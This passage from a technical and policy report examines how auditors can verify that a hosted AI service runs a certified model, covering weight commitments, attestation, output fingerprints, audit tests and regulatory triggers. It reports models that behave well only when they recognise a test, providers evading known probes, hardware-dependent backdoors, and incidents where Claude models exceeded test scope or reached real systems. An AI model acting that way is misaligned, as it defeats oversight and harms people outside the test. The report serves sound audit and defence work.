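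The auditor still has to confirm that the commitment matches the tested copy. With Sable, anyone who has the weights can check this by recomputing the commitment. FlashProve's commitment includes secret random values, so the auditor would need to see those values or watch the provider create the commitment from the tested copy.

An auditor could also enrol a model without seeing its weights, by choosing the test questions and requiring a proof of each answer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combined such proofs to attest that a model with fixed, private weights had achieved a stated score for performance or fairness. At FlashProve's speed, proofs for 10,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one H100, which seems acceptable for an important certificate. But the auditor would learn only how the model behaved on those questions. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in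 Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that many cryptographic certification schemes do not guarantee that a model will behave in practice as it did during the audit.

Coslett's fingerprint would still require careful enrolment, since somebody has to record it from the audited model. For a certificate, it would also be a looser record than the commitment, because it accepted every distilled student in Coslett's experiments.

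A commitment to a model's weights has some value even before an audit. If a provider publishes one and proves that its responses came from those weights, outsiders can tell whether the model has changed since then, and the provider can't later blame a dangerous answer on another version.

### What trusted hardware attests

Trusted hardware avoids the cost of a mathematical proof by relying on attestation. The program runs in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which keeps it separate from software that the machine's operator controls. To connect a response with certified weights, the provider and the user could proceed as follows:

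1. The hardware hashes the serving software as it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The measured software hashes the weights before using them and refuses any that are not on the approved list.
3. The user sends a fresh random challenge, so that the provider can't replay an old answer.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the challenge and a public key created inside the protected area.
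5. The user checks the signature, confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the chip's key, and compares the measurement with the one in the certificate.
6. The user encrypts the prompt with the public key. Only the measured software can then read the prompt and answer it.

Without the last step, a provider could show the user a valid attestation from one machine and send the prompt to another.

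The signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's keys. Each chip has its own secret key, and a chain of certificates links that key to a root key that the manufacturer controls. Song notes that users therefore have to trust the manufacturer's root keys and firmware, as well as the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. Users don't have to trust any of these to check a proof of inference.

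Users also have to trust whoever reviewed the software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* warns that a measurement identifies software without showing that it is safe. An approved program that can export the weights can still do so after a successful attestation. By the same reasoning, a program that can load an adapter after it starts could change the model without changing the measurement. The auditor should confirm that the approved software hashes everything it loads and can't replace any of it later.

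Routine updates also create work, because each new version of the serving software has a new measurement. Somebody has to review the version and add its measurement to the certificate before users can accept it. A reproducible build would let the auditor confirm which source code produced the new program.

### Attestation for frontier models

The largest models run on many chips at once. An attestation covers only the chip that produced it, so a verifier needs evidence from each chip that handles part of the model. The connections between the chips also need protection.

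Providers also use several kinds of chip. In a November 2026 video for investors, which the software developer Simon Willison transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company trains and serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD. Each chip family needs its own serving software, so a certificate for Claude would need approved measurements for four sets of software and a suitable form of attestation for each family. Song notes that the usual approach for confidential graphics chips does not extend to TPUs or Trainium.

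A provider could send users who need evidence to a smaller group of machines that can produce it. This would help a hospital that agrees in advance to use only those machines. But the certificate would cover only the attested part of the service, and the provider would have to make that clear to everyone else using the same model name.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models on protected hardware, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft open standard for controlling where a model can run. Its main purpose is to protect a developer's weights on a customer's computers. The customer receives encrypted weights, and a separate service called a key broker releases the decryption key only to approved software on approved hardware.

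The manifest specifies the weights, the acceptable measurements and the hardware evidence the broker must require. The developer and the custodian, who operates the broker, both sign it. When a server requests the key, the broker sends a fresh challenge and checks the server's attestation against the manifest. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key so that only that server can use it. The server must renew its permission regularly, and if permission lapses, it must stop serving and erase the key.

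This arrangement could make a model's ability to run on those machines depend on its certificate. The manifest could list only certified weights and audited serving software, and the broker could refuse to renew permission after a regulator withdrew the certificate. Developers can also link the manifest to an OpenSSF signature, which shows who published the weights.

The public demonstration tests only the decision to release the key. The broker releases a placeholder key when it receives an approved measurement and refuses when it receives an altered one. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, acknowledges in the foundation's article that the attestations are synthetic and that the example neither loads weights nor uses a protected area of a chip. The standard's 91 automated checks passed, but they use synthetic certificates and don't cover the cryptographic verification of graphics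 chips.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, including an Nvidia H100 and servers with AMD and Intel processors (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The public demonstration can't confirm this, so a regulator would need to repeat the exchange on the machines a provider intends to use. Physical attacks on confidential-computing chips have been documented, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved that problem.

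Even a flawless key broker controls access only to the certified weights. A host could obtain the key, load the certified model on approved hardware and answer users with a different model on another machine. The broker would not detect this, because the certified model would be running where the manifest allows. To rule this out, users would have to check the server's attestation themselves and encrypt their prompts so that only that server can read them.

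## What can an auditor establish from outputs alone?

An auditor who sees only outputs can often show that a service is not running the claimed model, but can't prove that it is running exactly the certified one. Most outside auditors and users are in this position, because they see neither weights nor activations and few providers offer them an attestation or a proof. Some output tests use the scores or rankings that a model gives to possible next tokens, while others use only its text.

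### Scores that lie on an ellipse

The last steps of a language model's computation restrict which scores it can produce. The software rescales the final hidden state to a fixed length, so every possible state lies on the surface of a sphere. The output layer then multiplies the state by a table of weights to get a score, called a logit, for each token. This multiplication stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, ICLR 2026) proposes using this ellipse as the model's signature.

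Suppose a tiny model has hidden states of two numbers, a and b, and a vocabulary of three tokens. Normalisation ensures that a² + b² = 1, and the output layer computes the logits

s₁ = 2a, s₂ = b, s₃ = a + b.

A hidden state of (0.6, 0.8) gives logits of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.4. For every prompt, the first two logits lie on the ellipse (s₁/2)² + s₂² = 1, and the third equals s₁/2 + s₂. If a service returned 1.8, 0.8 and 1.7, the third logit would still equal s₁/2 + s₂. But the first two would give 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45 instead of 1, so the logits must have come from another model.

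In a real model, the ellipse has thousands of dimensions. The verifier needs only the weights of the output layer and one complete set of scores, not the rest of the model or the user's prompt. Finlayson and colleagues tested four open-weight models and an earlier checkpoint of one of them. The model that had produced the scores was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude.

A forger without the weights would have to work out the ellipse from the model's answers. For hidden states of d numbers, this takes about d(d + 3)/2 sets of scores, or 8.4 million when d is 4,096. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough data would have cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. The computing time for the best known method grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling d multiplies it by 64. These requirements make forgery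 difficult in practice, but they don't provide a cryptographic guarantee against it.

The provider of a certified model has its weights, so it could run a different model and adjust the scores to lie on the certified model's ellipse. The signature is therefore more useful against a reseller that claims to forward requests to a closed model but has never had that model's weights.

The signature also covers only the output layer. Fine-tuning earlier layers could remove a model's refusals without changing the ellipse. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes this limit for a simpler signature, which uses only linear relationships like the one that fixed s₃ above. If the scores change but the signature doesn't, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned part of the model. Quantisation also usually leaves the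 output layer unchanged, so an ellipse check would probably accept both an approved 8-bit version and an untested 4-bit one.

Few users can run the check, because it requires the probabilities of thousands of tokens. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider from which users could get these probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds.

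### Rankings instead of scores

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a signature that uses only the order in which a model ranks the possible next tokens, not their probabilities.

The order in which a model ranks tokens can identify it because its output weights limit which orders it can produce. Suppose a model's hidden state is a single number h, and its output weights for tokens A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3. It ranks the tokens C, B, A when h is positive and A, B, C when h is negative, and can never produce the other four of the six possible orders. Larger hidden states allow more orders, but still only a tiny fraction of those possible with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

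The verifier checks a ranking by testing whether any hidden state could produce it with the certified output layer. Standard optimisation software can do this, although each attempt took two to three minutes for Olmo 3 8B. The signature is sensitive to very small weight changes. After a single training step that changed no weight of a small Pythia model by more than 0.000122, the updated model could not have produced any of the 100 full rankings tested.

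Short rankings are much less informative, since many models can put the same few tokens first. In a test of one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, the verifier needed the top 2,481 tokens to rule out the version trained to follow instructions. If an API lets users ban tokens, a user can recover a ranking this long by repeatedly banning the top token and asking again. But that takes thousands of requests, which is impractical for routine checks.

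The title calls rankings "unforgeable" in the sense that it is very hard to find an output layer that can produce a given set of them. The proof starts with hidden states of two numbers, so each token can be drawn as a point on a plane. The hidden state sets a direction, and the ranking is the order of the points along it. As the direction rotates, neighbouring points swap places one pair at a time. Deciding whether any arrangement of points would produce a given list of swaps is already known to be very hard, and a fast method of forgery would also solve that problem.

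The forging problem is therefore NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. This result covers only the worst case, and Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that typical cases might be easier and that a forger might be able to fake individual rankings without rebuilding the output layer. Their experiments are encouraging, though. They tried to imitate a small random table of weights, and even when an attempt reproduced all 48 rankings it was given, it could produce none of 2,000 others from the same table.

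For certification, the ranking signature has the same main limits as the ellipse. It depends only on the output layer, and a provider that has the certified weights doesn't need to forge it.

### One-word answers

Most services return only text, so their users need statistical tests to identify the model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) identifies models by asking them to make trivial choices, such as picking a random number from 1 to 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. In these tests, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

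Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages, which gave 40 sets of answers per model. The whole survey cost about $34. To compare two sets, the test uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(m) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2,

where p and q are the two distributions of answers, m is their average and H measures how unpredictable a distribution is, in bits. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always says "heads" and another says it half the time, m is 75% heads and the divergence is 0.81 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.31.

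| Questions used, out of 40 | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

At the equal error rate, the test rejects genuine models at the same rate as it accepts other models. A rate of 7.3% is impressive for one-word answers but too high for decisions about certificates. If 2% of endpoints were serving the wrong model, only about a fifth of the endpoints that failed the test would actually be doing so.

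Even this may be optimistic for the cases that matter most. Bruckner compared every model with every other, so most of the wrong models were unrelated to the claimed one rather than close copies of it. The genuine trials compared two halves of one collection of answers, but an auditor would often need to compare answers from different hosts. The AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference came from another provider. The survey also left out models that can't answer without reasoning first.

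### When an honest provider changes a setting

An auditor can use a statistical test to detect a real change and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents, which write and run software for users. A provider can add a system prompt, change how words are sampled or switch off step-by-step reasoning without changing the model's weights.

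Each of six existing tests wrongly flagged honest providers running Qwen3.5-27B in at least one of nine authorised configurations. Three of the tests, including IRIS, did so in every audit where the provider had switched reasoning off. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which introduced IRIS, had reported that it flagged a smaller change, a modest shift in temperature, only 8% of the time.

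The false accusations came mainly from comparing measurements with only one authorised configuration. Lu and colleagues made false accusations in 68.6% of honest Qwen3.5-27B audits when they compared their measurements with the default configuration alone, but in 1.4% when they compared the same measurements with all nine authorised configurations. Across six settings with open-weight models, the average false accusation rate of the default-only comparison rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew fourfold, because a larger sample makes a test more likely to detect any difference, including an authorised one.

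Loosening the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a threshold loose enough to accept all three authorised configurations of Qwen3.5-27B also accepted three modified copies of the model, including one with its refusals removed. On a standardised scale, the authorised configurations differed from the default by 4.6 to 13.5 units, while the modified copies differed by only 1.7 to 3.1.

CertClaim instead tests the service against each authorised configuration separately:

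1. The auditor runs the genuine model on coding tasks in every authorised configuration and records its behaviour, such as how it moves between inspecting, editing and testing code.
2. The auditor gives the suspect service similar tasks, plus separate probe questions.
3. For each configuration, the auditor pools the genuine and suspect results and shuffles them 1,999 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The probe questions have their own tests.
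4. The auditor combines all the evidence about a configuration into one p-value, and rejects the provider's claim only if every configuration has a p-value of 5% or less.

The order in the last step is important. Suppose that a provider serves a 4-bit copy and the results are as follows:

| Authorised configuration | p-value from coding behaviour | p-value from probe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 |
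| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.40 |

The coding behaviour fits the genuine model with reasoning on, and the probe answers fit it with reasoning off, so a verifier who considered them separately would find an innocent explanation for each. But an honest service has to be in one configuration or the other, and testing each configuration gives a p-value of 0.001. Doubling this to allow for the two tests gives 0.002, so the verifier rejects both configurations.

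In the experiments, combining evidence within each configuration caught every 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B that the provider had disguised with authorised settings. Choosing a configuration separately for each kind of evidence caught 66.7%. For a 6-bit copy of Devstral, a coding model from Mistral, the rates were 100% and 33.3%. Across all disguised substitutes, the average rate rose only from 93.2% to 96.0%, so combining evidence within each configuration matters mainly for the closest copies.

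### How accurate CertClaim is

The full experiments covered services claiming to run eight models, three open-weight and five closed, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They used 44 models in total and about 37,000 coding sessions, divided into 18 combinations of claimed model, agent software and task set. CertClaim had an average AUC of 0.992 and made the right decision 97.3% of the time. None of the six existing tests had an average AUC above 0.77.

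| Substitute | CertClaim's AUC | Best AUC of an existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | 1.000 | 0.877 |
| Another model from the same developer | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Further-trained or edited copy | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Quantised copy | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Merged copy | 0.877 | 0.728 |

The third row is especially relevant to safety because it includes a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed. Few structural methods have published results for this kind of copy. The weak result for merged copies comes mostly from Devstral, which Lu and colleagues blended with small amounts of its predecessor. These blends changed the agent's behaviour less than authorised settings did, and sending more probe questions barely helped.

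CertClaim's mathematical guarantee limits false accusations to 5%, provided that an honest service stays in one listed configuration throughout the audit. The guarantee doesn't cover a provider who adds an unlisted system prompt or changes settings partway through. In one of the 18 combinations, the measured rate was 7.1%, but the researchers still counted this result as valid because sampling error could explain the excess.

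*API-TAIL* (2026) provides separate evidence that testing against many legitimate configurations works outside coding. It targets a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights but only text from the service. Unlike the recomputation methods, it doesn't need the provider's random seed or settings. For each response, the auditor calculates

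z = (S − E) / σ,

where S measures how surprising the text is to the claimed model, E is the surprise expected from that model's own text and σ is its usual variation. A response with S = 60, E = 45 and σ = 4 has a z of 3.75. The auditor adjusts for the service's overall temperature, counts the responses with z above 3, and compares the count with those from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 real endpoints that appeared honest. In 13 of 16 cases, 200 responses gave it at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that answered 10% of requests. It can readily detect a different company's model, but it had no chance of detecting Qwen3.6-27B served under the name of its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, when the older model ran on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings.

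### The effect of a long conversation

Even with the right weights and settings, earlier messages can change a model's answers. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) asked nine models for random choices after long conversations and compared them with answers from new conversations. The test wrongly flagged five of the nine in more than 15% of sessions, and Gemma-3-27B in every one. Gemma's "random" digit was usually 3 in new conversations and 7 in long ones.

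Earlier turns in a conversation can make it harder to detect that one model has replaced another. When DeepSeek's model took over conversations that Claude Sonnet had begun, it partly adopted Claude's style, and a text classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72%.

Tian addresses both problems by giving the claimed model the same conversation history. The auditor sends the conversation to the official service four times, then ranks the suspect reply and the four genuine ones by how typical they are of the claimed model. A genuine reply has a one in five chance of coming last, so one last place is weak evidence, but the chance of coming last at four separate turns is 1 in 625. In tests on two closed models, the method wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of substitutions after four turns.

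The official service is a good reference for checking a reseller, but not for checking the developer that runs the service. If the developer has changed the model, both sides of the comparison may have changed. The auditor would need continuing access to the certified model, because nobody can collect replies in advance to conversations that haven't happened. For CertClaim, the auditor could save reference results at enrolment, as long as they cover every authorised configuration and later audits use the same kinds of task.

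### A provider who knows the test

None of these tests is guaranteed to catch a provider who has tuned a substitute to pass it or who can recognise the auditor's requests. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that a party who knew a test's exact contents could evade it completely, while one who knew only the general method rarely could. This supports Ristea and Mavroudis's suggestion of a private, changing set of probes. Making the probes resemble ordinary requests also helps, as Lu and colleagues found that audit tasks taken from real software projects were much harder to recognise than invented ones.

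A cooperative provider can let the auditor build a secret into the service. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, the auditor secretly chooses a set of words for each enrolled model and trains an adapter that makes the model use them more often in the summaries of its reasoning. Later, the auditor counts those words in the summaries users receive. This check needs no access to the running system, but it tests only the summary, so the provider could still use a different model to write the answer.

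Output tests are still valuable alongside structural evidence because an auditor can run most of them without asking the provider's permission. An auditor using ordinary customer accounts might also notice if users' requests go to a different machine from the one that passed a structural check. A failed test would give the auditor a reason to demand a recomputation or proof of the suspect responses, though it would not identify what had changed.

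## What does a confirmed model identity leave unproved?

With a perfect identity check, a hospital could be certain that the weights an auditor tested in March had produced every answer it received in June. The hospital still wouldn't know whether the provider had changed the software or instructions around those weights, or whether the auditor's findings were right.

### The parts of the system outside the weights

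A provider can change the system prompt, filters, retrieval, tools and routing without changing the model's weights. Abraham and Bucknall also include the inference budget and the tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens). The provider can change sampling settings too.

The system prompt is probably the easiest to change because it is ordinary text, as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to curb GPT-4o's sycophancy showed.

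A missing safety filter can go unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that might help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have exposed the problem. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

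Tools affect what a model can do, as well as what it can write. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Without a controlled comparison, we can't tell how much the missing safeguards contributed. But the same weights on an isolated network could not have reached anyone outside it.

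The people who run a test can also be wrong about its configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. An auditor who copied "no internet access" from the test plan into a certificate would have certified the wrong configuration. Testing the connection and recording the result would be safer.

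Routing can put two models behind one name. Anthropic has said that Fable 5 falls back to Opus 5 for biology requests with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as questions about virology or toxicology. An auditor who sampled only everyday questions would find Fable 5 every time, while a virologist using the same service would get answers from Opus 5. To cover both cases, the auditor would have to enrol both models and the rule for choosing between them. The fallback is a safety measure, so a certificate that allowed only Fable 5 might make the service more dangerous.

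Public examples of harm from a change in retrieval are harder to find, but the mechanism is simple. If a hospital's assistant looks up doses in a folder of guidelines and someone replaces one with an outdated version, the certified model may accurately repeat the wrong dose.

Sampling settings change how often a model does something unlikely. The serving bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen, was a fault of this kind. Suppose that after a dangerous question a model gives a score of 5 to a token that begins a refusal and 0 to one that begins to comply, and that no other token is possible. At temperature T, the chance of complying is

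1 / (1 + e^(5/T)).

The chance that the model begins to comply is about 0.7% at a temperature of 1 and 7.6% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of zero, the model always refuses. An auditor who tested only at zero would record a perfect score, but a user who asked the question 100 times at a temperature of 1 would have about a 49% chance of getting at least one answer that began to comply.

The inference budget limits how much computation the model can use on a request, for example by capping the tokens it uses to reason before answering. In the CertClaim experiments, switching reasoning off changed Qwen3.5-27B's behaviour so much that three identity tests wrongly classified it as a different model every time. The budget also affects what a user can achieve through repeated attempts. If a model solves a hard task 5% of the time and the user can recognise a correct solution, 20 independent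 attempts raise the chance of success to about 64%. A certificate stating that a model cannot perform a dangerous task should therefore specify the budget the auditor allowed.

### What a hash can fix in advance

At enrolment, the auditor could hash many of these parts and list the hashes beside the weight commitment. Other parts vary with each request, so for those the auditor can approve only a rule or a range.

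| Part of the system | What the auditor can enrol | What varies with each request |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The wording of the template | Inserted details, such as the date |
| Safety filters | The filter, its thresholds and the rules for skipping it | The text it examines |
| Retrieval | The search software and a fixed set of documents | The documents it finds |
| Tools | The list of tools and their permissions | The results they return |
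| Routing | The routing rule and the hash of every model it can select | The model it selects |
| Sampling | The permitted settings | The random seed and any settings the user chooses |
| Inference budget | The maximum | The amount the model uses |

Trusted hardware could attest to the items in the middle column if the approved serving software hashed each file before loading it. Separate hashes are more useful than one combined hash because the verifier can see which file has changed.

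For the last column, the provider could hash the values and include the hashes in a signed record of each response. An investigator could then confirm what the model had received, including the conversation so far. But the auditor will almost never have tested that exact combination. The provider also doesn't control some of these inputs. For example, a manifest can fix the address of a drug database, but the database's owner can still change its contents.

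A hash of Anthropic's classifier would have matched throughout the eleven months when the filters were missing, because the classifier still existed but wasn't running. If the flag was an ordinary setting that the serving software accepted, a measurement of the software would have matched too. A signed record of which filters had run, attached to each response, would be stronger evidence. The verifier should treat a missing record as a failure, because the same fault may disable both the filter and the log.

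### The same weights on different hardware

Rounding differences between chips can lead two machines running the same model to choose different tokens, and the rest of their answers can then diverge. This may make little difference to the model's average safety score over many ordinary questions.

An average is less reassuring if someone has tampered with the model. The security company CertiK showed in *Weight2Shell* (2026) that weights with matching file hashes can behave harmlessly on one type of machine and harmfully on another.

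Matching hashes, and even a perfect attestation of the weights, can't justify applying test results from one type of chip to every other type. The auditor should test the model on each type the provider plans to use, and the certificate should list the hardware tested. For Claude, which runs on four families of chips, this could mean four rounds of testing. An auditor might run the full tests on one family and a smaller set on the others. The smaller set should catch ordinary numerical faults, but it could easily miss deliberately hidden behaviour.

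Recomputation could help here. If a verifier replayed a harmful answer on a machine where the model behaves harmlessly, the results would probably differ by much more than normal rounding could explain.

### When the evaluation missed something

If the auditor overlooked a backdoor in March, a perfect match in June proves that the backdoor is still there.

Better identity evidence can't raise confidence above the level the audit supports. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that a model is safe for a certain use, and a verifier is 98% sure that a service is running that model. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is about 88%. A perfect identity check would raise it only to 90%.

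Outside reviewers questioned the evaluation itself in the case of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. Anthropic judged that the models it had by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It argued in part that these models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected.

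Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

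Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. A deeper investigation might have made them more or less worried.

None of METR's doubts concerned which models were running. A customer who could prove that a service used one of these models would have good reason to apply both Anthropic's low rating and METR's reservations to that service. METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so better tools or a larger inference budget could raise the risk even if the weights stayed the same.

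Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a particular problem for certification because a model that behaves well only during tests can pass an audit and then behave badly in use with the same weights. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 position paper on authorising AI systems, cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

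Reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic about what its models can do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had previously concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion in the corresponding section of the company's February report.

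After discovering the missing biological filters, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, The Next Web reports. The February assessment did not cover the human feedback platforms.

Identity evidence becomes valuable once someone discovers such a mistake. If a certificate specifies the exact weights and configuration, a regulator can look for every service that still uses them, much as a manufacturer uses batch numbers to recall a faulty product. The regulator would have to guess which services to warn if the certificate listed only "Claude" or "GPT-4o".

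Even an accurate evaluation covers only certain uses. *The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that authorisation should attach to a deployment in a particular setting, because a model's ability can vary greatly between similar tasks. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. A hospital could therefore have the certified weights, prompt and filters and still use the model for something the auditor never examined. The paper suggests measuring the share of logged requests within the authorised use, which no check on the model could reveal.

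### Three triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger to replace vague references to "material" changes. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative.

| Trigger | What activates it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
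| Drift | A measurable shift in behaviour across a large set of fixed prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, inference budget or tokenizer | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Identity evidence fits the component trigger best, because it can show that a part has changed without measuring the effect. But the proposed list covers only parts outside the weights, so checking the weights alone would detect none of these changes. The verifier would also need hashes or attestations of the other parts. It would also make sense to add the weights to the list. A provider would then have to disclose a change of weights even if it expected users to notice no difference, and an outsider with identity evidence could catch one that did not.

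The drift trigger depends on behaviour, so output tests suit it better than structural tests, which did not detect the change in Coslett's distilled models. A failed identity check could still be a reason to run the drift tests earlier than planned.

For the capability trigger, identity evidence can only show that earlier measurements came from the same weights. Somebody still has to test what the model can do, and repeat those tests when it gains a new tool or a larger budget.

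Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise their systems for fixed tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but expect this to reduce the problem without eliminating it. Small changes can also add up. If the threshold is a fall of one percentage point in refusals, ten updates that each lower the rate by 0.9 points could together lower it by nine points without any of them reaching the threshold. To prevent this, the tester should compare each update with the certified version, not just with the previous update.

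Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to resist the proposal because it would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make unannounced changes. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Their proposal suits hosted services better than open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

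### When a harmless change breaks the match

A strict identity rule can also force a provider to repeat an audit after a change that doesn't affect safety, such as a routine software update. The more parts of the system the manifest includes, the more often this will happen. If a provider changes something once a week and an audit takes six weeks, the certificate will be about six changes out of date when the auditor issues it.

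Suppose a provider makes 50 changes a year, of which two affect the properties in the certificate. A full audit after every change would mean 48 unnecessary audits a year. A short screening test that caught 95% of the important changes and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones would cut the total to about seven full audits a year, but it would miss an important change roughly once every ten years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could do in the meantime, so a regulator might allow it for a customer-service assistant but not for a system that could help someone build a weapon.

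Some changes repair safety problems. When Anthropic turned its biological filters back on for contractors, it changed that service's configuration. A certificate that lapsed after any change would have lapsed just as the service became safer, and such a rule might lead a provider to delay or conceal a repair. But the provider's own view that a change is harmless isn't enough, since OpenAI expected the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic to be subtle.

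Separate hashes for each part of the system can limit how much the auditor has to retest. If only the system prompt has changed, the auditor can repeat the tests that used it and keep the results from tests of the model without any system prompt. New weights would normally require the full evaluation. If the provider needs to make an urgent repair, the certificate could remain provisionally valid for a few days while the auditor runs the relevant tests. A change that removes a protection should suspend the certificate immediately.

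## Where would identity evidence enter audits and certification?

The EU's AI Act and the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois impose duties when a model changes, but none requires technical proof that the served model is the one that was assessed. Identity evidence could still enter through duties these laws already contain, such as the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. It could also enter through the agreements that now place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

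| Law | Change that triggers a new assessment or disclosure | Who first judges whether a change qualifies | Compulsory outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" | The provider | Only for some systems |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model modified by another company | A modification that uses over a third of the original training computation | The company that made the change | No |
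| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" model | The developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The developer | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | The developer | Annual, from 2028 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system. For some systems, including certain biometric ones, an independent organisation called a notified body carries out the assessment and issues a certificate.

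The certificate must include the data needed to identify the system, but the Act does not specify what those data are. A name and version number would probably be enough. A notified body can ask to see the trained model's parameters only after other ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient, so it may certify a system without hashing the weights.

The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A failed hash check would show that something had changed, but somebody would still have to decide whether the change met this definition. High-risk systems must also log events that help identify possible substantial modifications. Regularly logging the hash of the loaded weights would suit that purpose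 well, though the Act doesn't require this.

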